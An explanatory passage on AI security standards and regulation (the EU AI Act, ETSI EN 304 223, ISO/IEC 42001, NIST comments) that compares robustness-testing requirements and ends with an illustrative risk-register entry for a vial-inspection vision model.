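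Technical standards are supposed to fill some of this gap. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them. If a provider follows a standard the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, it can presume that its system meets the matching requirement. Delays to this work were one reason for postponing the duties on high-risk systems. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The law that postponed them entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

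The vial model probably isn't high-risk under the Act, because medicines are not on its list of regulated products. The company would answer mainly to medicines inspectors, and could use Article 15 as a guide to what to cover.

### Voluntary standards

ETSI, a third European standards body, has published EN 304 223, a baseline security standard for AI that grew out of a UK government code of practice. It requires developers to design systems to withstand adversarial attacks, test their security before release, keep models under version control, and publish hashes of the model components they pass on so that recipients can check them. A major update counts as a new version and needs a new security test. The standard doesn't define how large a major update is, and the size of a change doesn't reliably predict its effect.

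ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for the whole organisation. A certified company must assess its AI risks at planned intervals and whenever it proposes or makes a significant change. The company identifies the risks itself and chooses its own tests. Following either standard doesn't by itself create a presumption that a system complies with the AI Act.

The table compares the texts. It leaves out the Cyber AI Profile, which is still an early draft, and IR 8621, which sets no requirements.

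| Text | Names adversarial inputs? | Test or pass mark | Model version | Unauthorised change | When to test again | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, framework core | No | Evaluation, no pass mark | Inventory of systems | Monitoring of behaviour | Regularly in operation | No |
| NIST, Playbook | Yes | Red-teaming, no pass mark | Version history | Monitoring for attacks and unusual behaviour | At set intervals | No |
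| Vassilev and colleagues | Yes | None | None | Classifies the attacks | None | No |
| DoD | Through MITRE's catalogue | Security assessment, no performance target | Through general security controls | Through general security controls | Annual reviews of controls, and updates where feasible | The guide isn't, but authorisation is |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Test against thresholds the provider sets | In the technical documentation | Measures where appropriate | After a substantial modification | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
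| ETSI EN 304 223 | Yes | Security test, no pass mark | Version control | Hashes and analysis of logs | After a major update | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Left to the organisation | Left to the organisation | Left to the organisation | Left to the organisation | New risk assessment after a significant change | No |

None of these texts sets a perturbation budget or a minimum robust accuracy. That is probably right for texts that cover so many kinds of system, since a pixel budget would be no use to a bank worried about false loan applications. But a customer learns almost nothing about how a model performs under attack from a statement such as "we follow the NIST framework". To judge that, the customer would need to ask for the budget, the attacks and the results.

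The texts are also vague about what counts as a version. A company could satisfy most of them with a version number and a hash of the model file, neither of which would show that a technician had changed the acceptance threshold.

### The dispute over requiring robustness

NIST invited comments while developing the framework, and some commenters disagreed about testing. Kratkiewicz and colleagues, at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, thought no single metric would be enough. They wanted organisations to measure the consequences of mistakes, the severity of attacks, and how quickly staff detect and recover from them. They also asked how an organisation should choose between conflicting goals, for example if making a model more robust made it less fair or less private.

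They are right to call for measurement, because weighing robustness against accuracy requires figures for both. They also acknowledge the limits of testing. Test results can mislead if someone has poisoned the training data, and nobody knows how a system that keeps learning will develop. They wanted a public catalogue of weaknesses in AI systems, like the ones for ordinary software, but expected this to be difficult because a weakness may depend on how a particular model was trained.

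CalypsoAI, which sells validation of AI models, asked for independent testing before deployment. It argued that buyers of a ready-made model have only the vendor's word that it works. Croce and Hein's retests of published defences support the case for independent testing, since even researchers had overrated their own models, and a vendor has more reason to exaggerate.

CalypsoAI's argument for automation is weaker. The company claims that red-teaming takes at least 8 to 15 months and that automated testing cuts this to days or hours, but it gives no evidence for either figure. Automated attacks can also miss weaknesses that adaptive attacks find. In its comment, CalypsoAI also wrongly says that measures such as precision and recall show only how a model performs on its training data, when a tester can calculate them on any labelled data. CalypsoAI would profit from a rule that required independent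 validation, which is a reason to check its claims but doesn't make them wrong.

In its published framework, NIST states that organisations should test AI systems before deployment and regularly in operation. Under Measure 1.3, regular assessments should involve independent assessors, internal experts who weren't the system's front-line developers, or both. A company can therefore meet this measure by using staff from another department.

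AI Village's *The AI RMF Does not Address Common Needs* objects to the framework's emphasis on robustness. AI Village is a community of people who work on AI security. The author draws on experience in spam and malware detection and says the views are personal. The paper argues that robustness reduces accuracy, that it can make a system less secure, and that most models don't last long enough for the framework's approach to suit them.

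Training against attacks does make today's models less accurate, and small losses can matter a lot. The author says that a malware detector needs 99.99% accuracy to be usable, because analysts can't handle the false alarms that a less accurate one would raise. If a detector scans a million harmless files a day, it raises 100 false alarms at 99.99% accuracy and 1,000 at 99.9%. If training against attacks caused that drop, analysts might stop reading the alarms. The author raises the same worry about medicine, where a model that resists attacks could misdiagnose more patients.

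The claim that robustness can reduce security is plausible but unproven. Training against small perturbations does little against an attacker who can make large ones, as malware writers often can. If the training also lowers ordinary accuracy, the attacker may bypass the detector sooner. But the source includes no measurements of how long a bypass takes with and without such training, and no survey to support its statement that nearly all security specialists have rejected the academic definition of robustness. A company could settle the question for its own detector by having the same red team attack both versions.

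The paper's criticism doesn't apply to every kind of robustness. One of its examples is Facebook's spam model, which in 2018 ignored message content and relied on user behaviour, because spammers can change their words much more easily than their behaviour. Using inputs that an attacker can't easily control also makes a model harder to manipulate. The leak test on the vial line has the same advantage.

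The point about short-lived models is the most useful of the three. Malware models need retraining about once a month and spam models perhaps once a week, so a robustness test that takes six weeks would be out of date before it finished. The author would rather measure time-to-bypass and response time. Suppose attackers are equally likely to find a bypass on any day and need $m$ days on average, and that each retraining, every $L$ days, closes whatever they have found. The expected number of days per cycle on which a bypass works is

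$$L - m\left(1-e^{-L/m}\right).$$

With $m = 60$ and monthly retraining, the system is exposed for 6.4 days in 30. Weekly retraining cuts this to about 1.7 days. If the company keeps the monthly schedule but fixes each bypass within two days of its first use, the system is exposed for about 0.9 days. A fast response can therefore reduce exposure more than frequent retraining, if somebody notices the bypass.

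The assumption that retraining removes the vulnerability is weak. An unnoticed bypass that exploits a fragile feature of the data may keep working from one model version to the next.

The author says that most models are disposable but gives no figure for how many are short-lived. The argument fits spam filters much better than it fits a medical device or the vial model, which may run unchanged for a year. The vial company also faces one possible attacker, while a spam filter faces thousands who try every day.

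Separating robustness testing from robustness training resolves some of the disagreement. Testing takes time and money but doesn't make a model less accurate, though a high pass mark can, because the company may have to retrain the model to reach it. The NIST framework calls only for evaluation, and the Playbook lists robust training as one of several possible countermeasures. The author replies that companies will treat voluntary advice as best practice, and that makers of medical devices were already adding robustness to comply. The comment doesn't name any of these companies, but the lawyers' view of the Cyber AI Profile suggests that the worry is reasonable. A sentence in the framework about the loss of accuracy would have addressed much of it.

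*The AI RMF Does not Address Common Needs*, the version of the comment filed with NIST, recommended several changes, and the published texts contain some of them. It recommended that the list of things to evaluate under Measure 2 refer back to the risks each organisation had identified, and most of the entries now do. It called for time-to-bypass and response time, and the Playbook suggests both as metrics. These similarities don't prove that NIST was responding to this comment. The comment also called for a guaranteed response time and a schedule for replacing models, but the framework's core contains neither.

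### A risk-register entry for the vial model

A risk register lists an organisation's known risks and what it has done about each. An entry such as "Adversarial attack: tested, low risk" has too little detail for anyone to decide whether the test still applies after a change, though it might satisfy Measure 2.7. The entry below has enough detail for that. All of its numbers are invented.

| Field | Entry |
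|---|---|
| Threat | The glass supplier prints a faint pattern on cracked vials so that the camera accepts them (black-box evasion, NISTAML.025) |
| Attacker's means | Controls the glass and has a substitute model, but can't reach the weights or the image files. Up to ten attempts a year |
| Budget | For image files, $\ell_\infty$ of 2/255. For printed glass, any pattern that two inspectors fail to notice |
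| Pass marks, set before testing | Robust accuracy on cracked vials of at least 85%, and at most two vials a year reaching patients on average, both at the pessimistic end of the 95% interval |
| Image test | White-box gradient attack from ten starting points, then an attack that uses only scores. The model still rejected 450 of 500 cracked vials, or 90% (interval 87% to 92%) |
| Glass test | 20 patterns designed on a substitute model, each printed on three cracked vials. Two patterns fooled the camera every time, or 10% (interval 1% to 32%) |
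| Estimated harm | 0.7 vials a year reach patients on average, or 1.4 at the pessimistic end. One successful attack sends about 100 |
| Other protection | The leak test, and staff who examine rejected vials |
| Version identity | Version 3.2, identified by the hash of a signed manifest that lists the weights, image filter, acceptance threshold, camera driver and serving software. The line checks every file against it at each load |
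| Owner | The head of quality, who can stop the line |
| Test again if | Any file in the manifest changes, the camera or type of glass changes, researchers publish a relevant new attack, inspectors find ten or more errors in a weekly sample of 1,000, or 12 months pass |
| Response | Hold the supplier's deliveries within four hours and inspect by hand |

The harm estimate uses the same assumptions as the earlier risk estimate. The least certain is the 2% chance that the supplier tries at all, which the purchasing department should review once a year. The glass test also used only 20 patterns. Printing 100 would narrow the interval considerably, and if ten of them worked, the pessimistic estimate would fall from 1.4 vials a year to about one.

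The entry's owner should be someone who can act on it. The engineer who trained the model would have to judge their own work and then persuade a manager to stop production. The head of quality has less reason to defend the model and can stop production without permission.

Suppose a contractor installs a new camera driver on a Tuesday night. When the line loads its files on Wednesday morning, the driver's hash doesn't match the manifest, so the line doesn't start. The head of quality first has to find out whether anybody authorised the change. If nobody did, the company restores the signed files and investigates a possible intrusion. If somebody did, the engineers can restore the old driver and keep the line running on version 3.2 while they test the new driver on a spare camera. They repeat the ordinary test and both attack tests, then record the results in a new entry under a new manifest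 hash. They leave the old entry unchanged so that an investigator can later see what the company knew about the configuration running on any given day.
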